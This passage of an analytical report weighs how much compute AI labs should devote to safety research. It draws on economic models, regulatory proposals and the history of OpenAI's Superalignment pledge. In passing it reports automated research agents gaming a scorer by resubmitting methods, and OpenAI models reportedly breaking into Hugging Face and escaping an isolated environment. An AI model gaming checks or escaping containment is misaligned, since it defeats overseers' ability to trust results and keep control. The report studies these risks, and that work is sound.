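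The random runs measure only how often spending is worthwhile within Jones's ranges. Nobody has measured how much safety the money buys, so the runs can't establish how likely spending is to be worthwhile in reality. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so his 1 percent is below both medians.

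These percentages describe what a whole country should be willing to spend, not what a lab should. A company that bears only a small part of the harm has no reason to spend as much. Jones suspects that governments need to step in, and asks whether they should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Shulman and Thornley also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations. They think democratic governments can't base policy on an argument that gives enormous weight to the far future, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

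### What removing the risk would be worth

Growiec and Prettner calculate what a planner acting for humanity would give up to remove the risk completely. In their main scenario, AI raises growth from 1.75 percent to 30 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year. In return for that growth, the planner would tolerate up to a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction if the coefficient of risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28 percent if it is 1.5 and about 1 in 87,000 if it is 2. They prefer a value above 1 because most studies of individuals find one, but they caution that individuals' attitudes to risk may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat extinction.

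The calculation of how much consumption to give up for safety uses only a coefficient of 1, since a more cautious planner would either refuse the AI or give up almost everything. Even with a coefficient of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption would be growing so fast that people who gave up seven eighths of it would be back at today's level after about seven years. To remove a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk 50 years later, the planner would give up about 25 percent.

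These figures are upper limits on a safety budget rather than recommended budgets, because Growiec and Prettner don't model how spending reduces the risk. In the illustration with a 5 percent risk, society should be willing to pay up to $410 trillion to remove the risk, but the best budget was $148 billion or $1.15 trillion, depending on the cost of halving the risk. Spending anywhere near the upper limit would have been very wasteful, because the later dollars would have barely reduced the risk.

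Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. They compare their results with about $50 million of spending on catastrophic AI risk in 2020 and about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. Both numbers are out of date, but even a hundred times as much money would be a tiny fraction of world consumption. Their conclusion is plausible if more spending would reduce the risk appreciably, but we can't determine that from their model.

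### The proposal to spend a third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They give no calculation for this figure and support it only by citing a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine learning safety.

Their reasons support a large increase in safety spending, but not any particular fraction of the budget, because the same reasons would support a fifth or a half equally well. They estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, and expect that more research could make progress because so little has been done. They think that training bigger models won't solve the problems by itself, and that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. But they admit that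 nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

Bengio and colleagues' one-third target also covers work on bias, representing the values of different populations, and defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. A lab could therefore meet part of the target with work it already does.

A large increase in safety research would slow a lab noticeably but not severely. Suppose a lab raises safety's share of its research compute from 6 percent to a third and takes all the extra compute from capability research. Under Gan's square-root rule, progress slows by 16 percent. An 18-month development period would take about 3.4 months longer if the lab's total compute stays constant, or two months longer if it doubles every six months, as in his scenario. If AI would end all death as soon as it arrived and no rival would get there sooner, a 3.4-month delay would lead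 to 17 million deaths, and the extra research would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.21 percentage points to make up for them. Someone who puts that risk at 5 percent may well believe that more than five times as much safety research could remove a twenty-fourth of it. But this argument can't justify the delay for someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent, because the required cut is larger than the whole risk.

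A fixed fraction makes the most sense if safety research has to grow in step with capability research. In the halving illustration it doesn't have to, so the best budget is a fixed sum. That sum, $148 billion, would be 30 percent of a $500 billion research budget but only 15 percent of a $1 trillion one.

Setting the budget as a fraction also has practical advantages. A fraction is easy to state, the budget grows with the company, and the safety team doesn't have to win an argument over every project. If every lab adopts the same fraction, none falls behind the others by keeping to it. In Gan's model, a regulator who commits to constant shares before knowing how well safety research works does almost as well as one who knew in advance, provided that the safety work doesn't also advance capability. That supports choosing some constant share, although Gan tested it only in that model.

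The main danger of a fixed fraction is that a lab could spend the money on whatever is easiest to label as safety. I think a third is a reasonable starting point for discussion, and a lab that proposes much less should show what its next safety projects would achieve.

### Whether safety research can use more compute

A large budget does little good if a safety team can't spend it well. Suppose that halving the risk costs $10 billion each time, but there are only enough good researchers and ideas to use $5 billion a year well. Spending $148 billion, the best budget for society, would then take 30 years. After five years, the risk would have fallen from 5 percent to 0.9 percent, and extra money would not have lowered it faster.

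AI may relieve part of the shortage of people. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compares such agents with human researchers. The study covers ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

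Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write the code and train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests of the failure and rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours or until their results stopped improving.

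For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so 6.4 hours of work by five agents costs about $130, not counting the chips for training. A researcher costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

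This is weaker evidence of good ideas than it appears. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, while the humans contributed about four ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing the results. If every method were equally likely to be the best, regardless of who proposed it, the best one would come from the agents 97 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct, and suggest that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them. Two of the three also work with Anthropic, which sells the model the agents run on.

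A more realistic test supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But the score covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it doesn't measure overall safety.

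For failures that a lab can already measure, then, a shortage of researchers may soon matter much less. Compute isn't the obvious limit either. Training all 1,601 methods the agents proposed, at half an hour each, would occupy our block of 10,000 chips for about five minutes, though running the agents and scoring their methods would take more. Adding agents would probably have diminishing returns. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods used the same basic approach, and larger training sets didn't improve the scores. When Chen and colleagues forced the agents to propose more novel methods, the results in broader tests were much better for one failure and worse for another.

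The agents need someone to build good tests, because without a test they have nothing to improve. Some failures are too new or too rare to have one, and those may be the most dangerous. The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. This didn't affect the reported results, but an agent that tried harder to cheat might produce safety research that only looks successful. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last when a model goes through a lot of further training.

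Research on harder failures could use far more compute. Some of these failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers would need many such runs to observe them reliably. If one trial takes 100 chips for ten days, it costs $48,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Our block can run 300 of these trials in a month, compared with 14.4 million of the half-hour experiments. Chen and colleagues therefore worry, as Chan and colleagues do, that safety could improve more slowly than capability.

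A lab that doesn't know whether its safety team would benefit from more compute can find out by experiment. It could double the team's compute for three months, let the team choose the additional projects, and compare their results with those of the projects the lab would have funded anyway. If the additional projects reveal serious flaws at nearly the same rate, the old budget was probably too small. If they reveal few, the lab should check whether the team lacked staff or good tests before taking the compute back.

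## Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

A lab that spends more on safety has to take the compute from its customers, who lose services right away, or from its capability research, which delays better models.

In the working paper on frontier compute that many of the earlier delay estimates come from, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research. He considers a regulator who wants to minimize the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator must limit how much service customers lose and may not delay any capability by more than a year.

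### How Gan's model works

The lab divides its compute into a share *x* for capability research, *s* for safety research and *i* for customers:

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

Capability, *F*, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can do all of a lab's coding. At 1, it outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Capability rises at the pace

*u* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*),

where *K* is the lab's total compute and φ(*F*) is how fast a model of capability *F* can do research with a given amount of compute. In the main scenario, *K* doubles every six months, and φ rises tenfold over the whole period because better models help to build their successors.

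Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*. Each month adds

0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)).

When the safety share is 5 percent, half of what the lab learns requires no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the share. Raising the share to 20 percent doubles that second half, so the lab learns one and a half times as fast.

The hazard is the probability per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already:

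hazard = (*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *u*) × e^(−*S*).

Gan calls *h* state risk, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month. Each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. He calls *k* step risk, the danger from training a stronger model, which depends on the size of the improvement, however long it takes. Safety knowledge reduces both. Every eight months, a lab with a 5 percent safety share learns enough to halve the hazard at any given capability and pace. With a 15 percent share, this takes about six months.

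Slowing capability research adds state risk at each level of capability, but the lab knows more about safety when it reaches the next level. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

Customers' benefit rises with the square root of the compute they use multiplied by the quality of the models. If their share falls from 45 percent to *i* and capability research stays on schedule, they lose a fraction

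1 − √(*i*/0.45)

of the services they would otherwise have received. In Gan's main comparisons the regulator may cost customers 11.5 percent of those services, or about two months' worth. That allows their share to fall to 35.2 percent.

### The reference case

In the reference case, the lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Capability goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent.

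Both figures are assumptions from the scenario mentioned earlier, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026. The AI Futures Project gave them only as an example and said it was highly uncertain about them. In the same example, strict regulation lowers the risk to 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the beginning would have this effect, and calculates from it how productive safety research must be. His model therefore can't show whether safety research works, because he assumes that it works well.

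The paper has a single author, who discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. He says he checked all of Claude's output. The paper's comparisons between policies are more informative than its risk levels, because many of the comparisons stay the same when the assumed risk changes.

### Spending early or late

If customers give up 9.8 percentage points of compute throughout the 18 months, the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. The regulator can reduce the risk further with the same total compute from customers by spending most of the safety compute early.

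| Schedule | Safety share, first 12 months | Safety share, last 6 months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 5 percent | 5 percent | 75 percent |
| Steady | 14.8 percent | 14.8 percent | 57.7 percent |
| Early | 25.8 percent | 5 percent | 52.1 percent |
| Late | 5 percent | 21.4 percent | about 69 percent |

Capability research keeps 50 percent of the compute in every row, and customers lose 11.5 percent of their services in the last three. The late schedule follows from Gan's formulas but is not in his paper. When he lets the safety share change at eleven points instead of one, the best schedule he finds starts by giving safety research more than a third of all compute and returns to 5 percent by about month 15. This schedule lowers the risk to 51 percent.

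Early spending works better partly because knowledge from the first year still protects people in the dangerous last three months. Customers also lose less when the spending comes early. By the end of the period the lab has eight times as much compute and its models are ten times as good, so the same share of compute is worth about 8.5 times as much to customers as at the start.

This advantage depends on Gan's assumption that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout the period. It would shrink if safety research became more productive as the models improved. Safety research would have to become more than three times as productive for the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute to rise over time instead of falling. That is plausible, since Gan assumes that better models speed up capability research tenfold. And if safety learning grew with the square root of the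 lab's total compute, instead of depending only on the safety share, safety research would benefit from that growth as much as customers do, which would remove much of the reason for spending early.

The AI Futures Project thinks that time gained late in the process is worth more, because the danger is greater then and smarter AI systems can help with the safety work. Gan's results conflict with this when he lets the regulator cut capability research as well as customers' compute, because the best cuts to research usually come near the start. His early schedule for taking compute from customers doesn't directly conflict with it, since those cuts don't slow capability. Bostrom's models support the AI Futures Project, because in them safety work progresses fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself.

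A lab can start spending on safety before it settles this completely. If it later finds that better models have made safety research much more productive, it can increase the safety share again, but a lab that waited can't go back and do the early work.

The results are more sensitive to how well safety research works than to when it happens. If a 12-month pause lowered the risk to 50 percent rather than 40, the best early schedule would leave a risk of 58 percent rather than 51. If safety research were a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, with the same underlying dangers, the risk would be 98 percent in the reference case and 97 percent with a steady 14.5 percent safety share. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once capability reaches 1, because an AI still under control could then help make its successors safe. If the state risk at that point continued, falling only as safety knowledge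 grew, the same steady share would leave a risk above 99 percent.

Starting from a lower risk reduces the risk that remains but doesn't change how the schedules rank. The best early schedule leaves a risk of 14 percent when the starting risk is 25 percent, and 2.6 percent when the starting risk is 5 percent.

### Which source costs customers less

Gan measures the cost of both sources in services that customers lose, including those they lose because better models arrive later.

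A delay may do the most harm at the end of the period. Gan assumes that once capability reaches 1, the lab no longer needs capability research. If customers can use all the compute this frees, their share of compute jumps to 95 percent, and any delay postpones the jump. If they can't use it, perhaps because the data centres suit training better than serving, their share stays at 45 percent and a delay harms them much less.

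The table shows what happens when a lab at the steady 14.8 percent safety share moves one more percentage point of compute into safety research.

| Source of the extra point | Fall in *H* | Services lost, as a share of the 18-month total | Fall in *H* per percent of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26 percent | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 2.11 percent | 0.019 |
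| Capability research, if customers can't use more than 45 percent | 0.041 | 1.18 percent | 0.035 |

Taking the point from capability research lowers *H* by 25 percent more, because it delays the end of the period by about three days and safety knowledge keeps growing in the meantime. Whether that is worth the cost depends on how much customers would gain at the end. Their services improve at that moment by a fraction

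√(*i*c/*i*) − 1,

where *i* is their share just before the end and *i*c is their share afterwards. With *i* at 35.2 percent, the improvement is 64 percent if they can use all the freed compute and 13 percent if they can't use more than 45 percent. Capability research is the cheaper source if the improvement is below 34 percent, which means that customers' share afterwards must be below 63.5 percent. Above that threshold, customers should give up the compute.

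At this budget, the source of the compute matters less than the timing. If customers can't use more than 45 percent, the best steady allocation gives 40.7 percent to capability research, 14.3 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The risk is then 54.8 percent, 2.9 percentage points lower than when all the compute for safety comes from customers, and capabilities arrive up to 1.2 months later. With an early schedule, also cutting capability research lowers the risk by only 0.9 points. If customers can use all the freed compute, cutting capability research has almost no benefit.

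### What reverses the answer

The 63.5 percent threshold comes from one set of assumptions, and plausible changes to them move it a long way. In the table, "capability research" means that taking compute from research loses less value even if customers can use all the compute research frees. "Customers" means that taking it from customers loses less value even if they can't use any more than they have in the reference case.

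| Assumption | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main scenario | 63.5 percent | depends on what customers can use |
| Capability research starts with 65 percent of compute | 97.4 percent | capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35 percent | 46.6 percent | customers |
| The pace of research barely responds to compute (exponent 0.3 instead of 0.5) | 98.2 percent | capability research |
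| The pace rises in proportion to compute (exponent 1) | 41.1 percent | customers |
| The value of services diminishes quickly (exponent 0.25 instead of 0.5) | 239.9 percent | capability research |
| The value of services diminishes slowly (exponent 0.75) | 42.9 percent | customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116 percent | capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2 percent | customers |

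A threshold above 100 percent means that customers could never use enough compute to change the answer.

The larger a lab's research share, the stronger the case for taking safety compute from research, because losing one point out of 65 slows a lab less than losing one out of 50. The argument favours cutting research when its share is above 64 percent and cutting customers' compute when it is below. Labs fall on both sides of that threshold. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. He concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, because paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But the other 73 percent isn't all research, so Anthropic's true research share could be below 64 percent.

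If the value of additional services diminishes quickly, customers gain little from the extra compute at the end of the period, so they lose little if it is postponed. Taking compute from them now also harms them more rapidly as the amount taken grows. One study that Gan cites estimates that when the price of model output falls by 1 percent, customers buy slightly more than 1 percent more. In his model, this means the value diminishes so fast that the compute should always come from capability research. The estimate covers only short-run responses, and customers probably respond more strongly once they have had time to build products around cheaper models.

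If safety research is very unproductive, slowing capability research mainly prolongs people's exposure to dangerous models. When safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, taking a percentage point of compute from capability research lowers the danger less than taking it from customers.

Each additional percentage point of service the regulator takes from customers hurts them more than the last, so it eventually becomes better to take compute from research. In the main scenario, this happens once the regulator takes more than 30 percent of customers' services.

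Another of Gan's arguments for taking compute from research depends less on these numbers. Anthropic is short of compute for its customers, yet it describes itself as a research lab first. If it keeps compute for research when it could sell more services, it presumably values the last unit of research above the revenue it gives up. Some of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which benefits Anthropic more than the public. A regulator who also counts the risk to everyone else would value the research less than Anthropic does, and would trim it before rationing customers any further. This seems persuasive, although some of the research may later lead to better services for customers.

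### Moving resources once a model becomes dangerous

The Institute for Progress, an American policy think tank, proposes that labs move resources away from some capability research done by AI systems if it proves dangerous. The government and companies would first decide which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to other work. The lab could bring existing AI to more people by serving customers and building new applications, or it could make further automation safer through research on the models themselves or on society's defences against them.

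The Institute for Progress lists some possible thresholds without endorsing any of them. One is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Another is someone using AI to make an effective biological weapon with cheap equipment. A third is a series of incidents in which misaligned AI causes a certain amount of harm.

For now, the Institute for Progress only wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to prepare guidelines for dividing resources between capability research and safety work, including plans to keep the companies commercially viable. It doesn't argue that today's automation already justifies moving any resources.

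Labs give up almost nothing under this approach if the danger never appears. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve may also be able to agree on a threshold, since those who expect slow progress won't expect to reach it. But the safety work may start too late. If a lab in Gan's scenario crossed the threshold after 12 months and only then raised its safety share by taking compute from customers, it would be on the late schedule, where the risk is 69 percent instead of 52. The Institute for Progress would take the compute from capability research, which would slow the lab down and probably bring the risk below 69 percent. But any model that can break widely used encryption is already dangerous, so a threshold for safety research should come well before a model can do that.

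Moving compute to customers also helps only if they can use it. The proposal treats wider use as a benefit of slowing dangerous research, and in Gan's model, moving more compute than customers can absorb adds no value.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project wants the law to set how AI companies divide their compute. One of its proposals, which it calls tentative, would require companies to use at least 70 percent for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, including any compute they donate to safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin by the time AI can do all of a company's coding, which is also where Gan's scenario begins. Its members' median estimates for when AI will be able to do this range from 2027 to 2030.

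The customer minimum could create a loophole. An outside firm could use the compute it rents to generate training data and sell the data back to the lab, and compute meant for customers would then improve the lab's models. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

Compared with Gan's reference case, customers would gain 25 percentage points of compute, safety research would gain 20 and capability research would lose 45. Under his formulas, these shares would lengthen the development period from 18 months to about 33 and cut the risk from 75 percent to about 12. The risk falls this far in the model because safety learning speeds up by about 60 percent and continues for 15 more months. But the AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped, which is less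 than the 15-month delay.

The paper favours a limit on the risk that each company may create over fixed shares of compute. In its example, the limit averages about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's plans. A company could then speed up when it had good evidence of safety, or withdraw a model that misbehaved, and would have a reason to use slower but safer methods. However, such estimates are subjective, and companies would press the assessors for favourable ones. A government could also use them to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a rule about shares of compute.

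Another proposal would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. The AI Futures Project projects that this would allow faster progress than the minimum shares while models are weak, and slower progress once they are strong.

It recommends testing a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now. The earlier estimate put Anthropic's safety research at around 4 percent of the company's total compute, so even a 5 percent minimum might require an increase.

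### When safety work speeds up capability

The two proposals and Gan's model are harder to apply if safety research also improves capability. A tool that shows why a model deceives its users might also show why it makes mistakes in mathematics. This capability spillover reduces what the lab gives up to do safety research, but leaves society less time before the next dangerous model.

People disagree about how much progress in safety depends on progress in capabilities. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* calls one position the capability-independent safety hypothesis. On this view, researchers can advance safety significantly using theory or older models such as GPT-2, while more capable models bring new dangers and do little to help solve them. Chen and colleagues' experiments give this view some support, because methods their agents developed on small models also worked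 on larger ones, though only for failures that were already well known.

Gan represents spillover with a fraction, *c*. Each unit of safety compute contributes as much to capability as *c* units of capability research, so the lab's effective capability compute is

*x* + *cs*.

He uses 0.2 for *c*, so moving ten points of compute from capability research to safety reduces capability work by only eight points. With the same adjustment, moving all of Anthropic's safety research compute to capability research would raise effective capability compute by 5 percent, rather than the 6.4 percent estimated earlier, because the safety work was already contributing to capabilities. Anyone who argues that safety research delays better models should subtract this contribution first.

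If customers give up the compute instead, the safety work speeds up capability progress. In Gan's scenario, raising safety's share of the compute from 5 to 14.8 percent brings the end of the period forward by about six days. The change is small because capability research already has half of the compute.

Under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, spillover would matter much more. The group assumes that the 25 percent for safety research would contribute as much to capability as another 5 percent of compute, which corresponds to the same *c* of 0.2. Capability research has only 5 percent of its own, so the spillover doubles its effective compute. In Gan's formulas, this shortens the development period from about 33 months to 28 and raises the risk from about 12 percent to 19. The ten-month delay would still fit within the year that China would need to catch up.

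Spillover also affects how much compute a regulator can require for safety. Suppose the regulator sets a 14.5 percent safety share, taken from compute that would have served customers, without knowing whether spillover exists. If it does, the risk is slightly higher, at 58.7 percent instead of 58.1, but customers also get better models sooner and so lose less service than the regulator allowed for. A regulator who knew this could take more compute from them without exceeding the limit on lost service, and lower the risk by a further 5.4 points. Not knowing how well safety research works matters far less. At this budget, it never added more than 0.15 points to the risk in the cases without spillover. Someone setting shares in advance may therefore benefit more from measuring spillover than from measuring the productivity of safety research.

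This result treats the earlier arrival of better models as a gain that can allow more safety compute. People who think society needs time to build defences against new capabilities would find it less attractive, because Gan's model includes only the lab's own safety knowledge.

A company that has to meet a minimum safety share will be tempted to choose safety projects that also do a lot to advance capabilities, or to relabel capability research as safety. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of the safety work that counts towards the minimum. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then fund the work alone and share the benefits with all its competitors. But publication could make the safety work less useful if companies avoided using their newest methods in that work to keep them secret. The AI Futures Project would therefore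 allow exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design. It would also start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be harmless even if companies effectively used all of it for capability research.

It describes one alternative as competitive with publication. Auditors would check that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models, and the government would then adjust the minimum. Auditors would need similar estimates to enforce the shares in Gan's model.

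A lab can keep such accounts without waiting for a regulator. In the earlier example of a lab with 100,000 chips, 3,600 did safety research. If *c* is 0.2, they contribute as much to capability as 720 chips used for capability research. The lab should still count all 3,600 as safety research, because the spillover doesn't reduce what they do for safety. But if the chips would otherwise have gone to capability research, the lab gives up only 2,880 chips' worth of capability work.

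## How safety budgets have been promised, cut and enforced

A lab that has decided what share of its compute to give to safety still has to keep to that share when a product team wants the same chips. The best-documented test began in July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to look for ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

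### What the 20 percent pledge covered

The words "secured to date" fix the total at what OpenAI had in July 2023, but leave unclear whether that included chips it had ordered and not yet received. The pledge is also vague about who would get the compute, because OpenAI dedicated it to solving a problem rather than to a team, and expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI did describe the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, which ruled out counting that existing work toward the pledge.

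The four years caused the most trouble. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said that nobody ever told it how to calculate the amount. It could have been 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI's compute doubled each year, which is an invented figure. The three readings then give safety very different shares of what the company actually had:

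| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the 2023 amount every year | 20 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 5 percent every year | 5 percent | 2.5 percent | 1.3 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 1 percent for three years, then 17 percent | 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.3 percent | 2.1 percent |

OpenAI promised four times as much compute under the first reading as under the other two. Under the last reading, nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken the promise.

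### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the 2023 amount. The team published research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

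In a 2026 New Yorker report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote that the team had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, according to four people who worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

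The New Yorker's percentages are shares of the company's total compute, while the pledge was a share of the 2023 amount. If OpenAI's compute had doubled by the time the sources were describing, 1 to 2 percent of the new total would be 2 to 4 percent of the old one. That is still below 5 percent a year, though by much less than the headlines suggest, and slow chips would widen the gap. What the team received fits the pledge only if most of the compute was due in the fourth year, but a company that meant to deliver most of it in 2026 and 2027 would have had little reason to dissolve the team in 2024. Other teams may have done work that counts towards the pledge, but neither article measured it. Most of the sources are anonymous, and some may hold grudges, but Leike also said publicly that his team had struggled for compute.

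OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It disputes the researchers' belief, reported in the New Yorker, that it kept better hardware for work that made money. After Leike resigned, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theories about future ones. This is a respectable view about which safety research to fund, but it doesn't explain what happened to the compute. Altman has also defended changing his mind in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him as saying that some people want a leader who never changes position, but that his field changes extremely quickly.

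He has a point, since few companies could sensibly fix a research budget for four years. But Leike told the New Yorker that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool", so some researchers probably stayed because of it. A public announcement that the plan had changed would have been useful to them.

### How researchers get compute

OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, according to Kahn. Between these reviews, researchers can ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. When executives declined the Superalignment team's requests, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team. Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

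Work with measurable revenue has an advantage in such a system even if the executives care about safety. The month-long experiment from earlier, which had a 1 percent chance of catching a $4 billion flaw, was worth more in expectation than serving customers. But in 99 cases out of 100, an executive who chooses the experiment will have $30 million less to show for the month, and in the remaining case the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. Anyone whose colleagues judge them by quarterly results will be tempted to serve customers instead.

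Frequent reviews also make long projects less attractive. A year-long project under a quarterly budget has to survive three reviews after it starts. If it has a 70 percent chance of surviving each, it has a 34 percent chance of being finished, so a team may do better to propose a small project it can finish in ten weeks.

When the numbers are uncertain, how much compute a team gets depends a good deal on who asks for it. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it compute. Five said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman and Altman returned within days. A sixth said the team had trouble getting compute from the start.

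Teams outside safety have lost out too. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, wanted to study how models could keep learning from new data. People close to him told The Irish Times that the leadership rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and he left in January 2026. The dispute was partly scientific, because the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the existing language models were more promising. Staff working on video and image models also felt neglected. This suggests OpenAI's executives favoured the main product over everything else, rather than singling out safety. A safety team in such a company will get compute most easily for work that improves the main product, which is also the work with the most capability spillover.

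Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the returns on its safety investments are unclear and that it has to divide limited funds between compute, expensive staff and safety, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

### Reorganised teams and rewritten pledges

A lab can also cut safety work by changing who does it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophic harm. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in separate teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risks. The change reportedly came at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and as the company prepared to go public. Altman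 had asked employees to drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that the leaders of OpenAI's research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin updated her article, *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), to treat the matter as disputed.

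The two accounts may describe the same reorganisation. If five specialists move from a central team to five product groups, the company still employs all five, and they may even catch problems sooner. But they could lose a manager who can refuse to approve a release without answering to the people who want it. Neither side has published how many people or chips the work had before and after July, so outsiders can't tell whether it shrank. Three senior people in related roles, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, had recently left, which is some reason for concern.

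Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for the next model. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version dropped this commitment, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning matches some of the models discussed earlier, in which one lab's restraint achieves little if rivals carry on. But the change removes the commitment in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. Publishing the new version was better than quietly ignoring the old one, because it gave employees and customers a chance to object. Still, the change shows that a company can rewrite a voluntary rule when following it becomes burdensome.

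### Pauses and staff moves in 2026

Both companies moved resources towards safety later that year. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment, according to Heath's TIME article *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Axios reported that the pause covered two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. A pause alone doesn't give safety researchers any compute. In one week that month, according to the figures cited earlier, other models took up most of the chips that the Astra models had stopped using.

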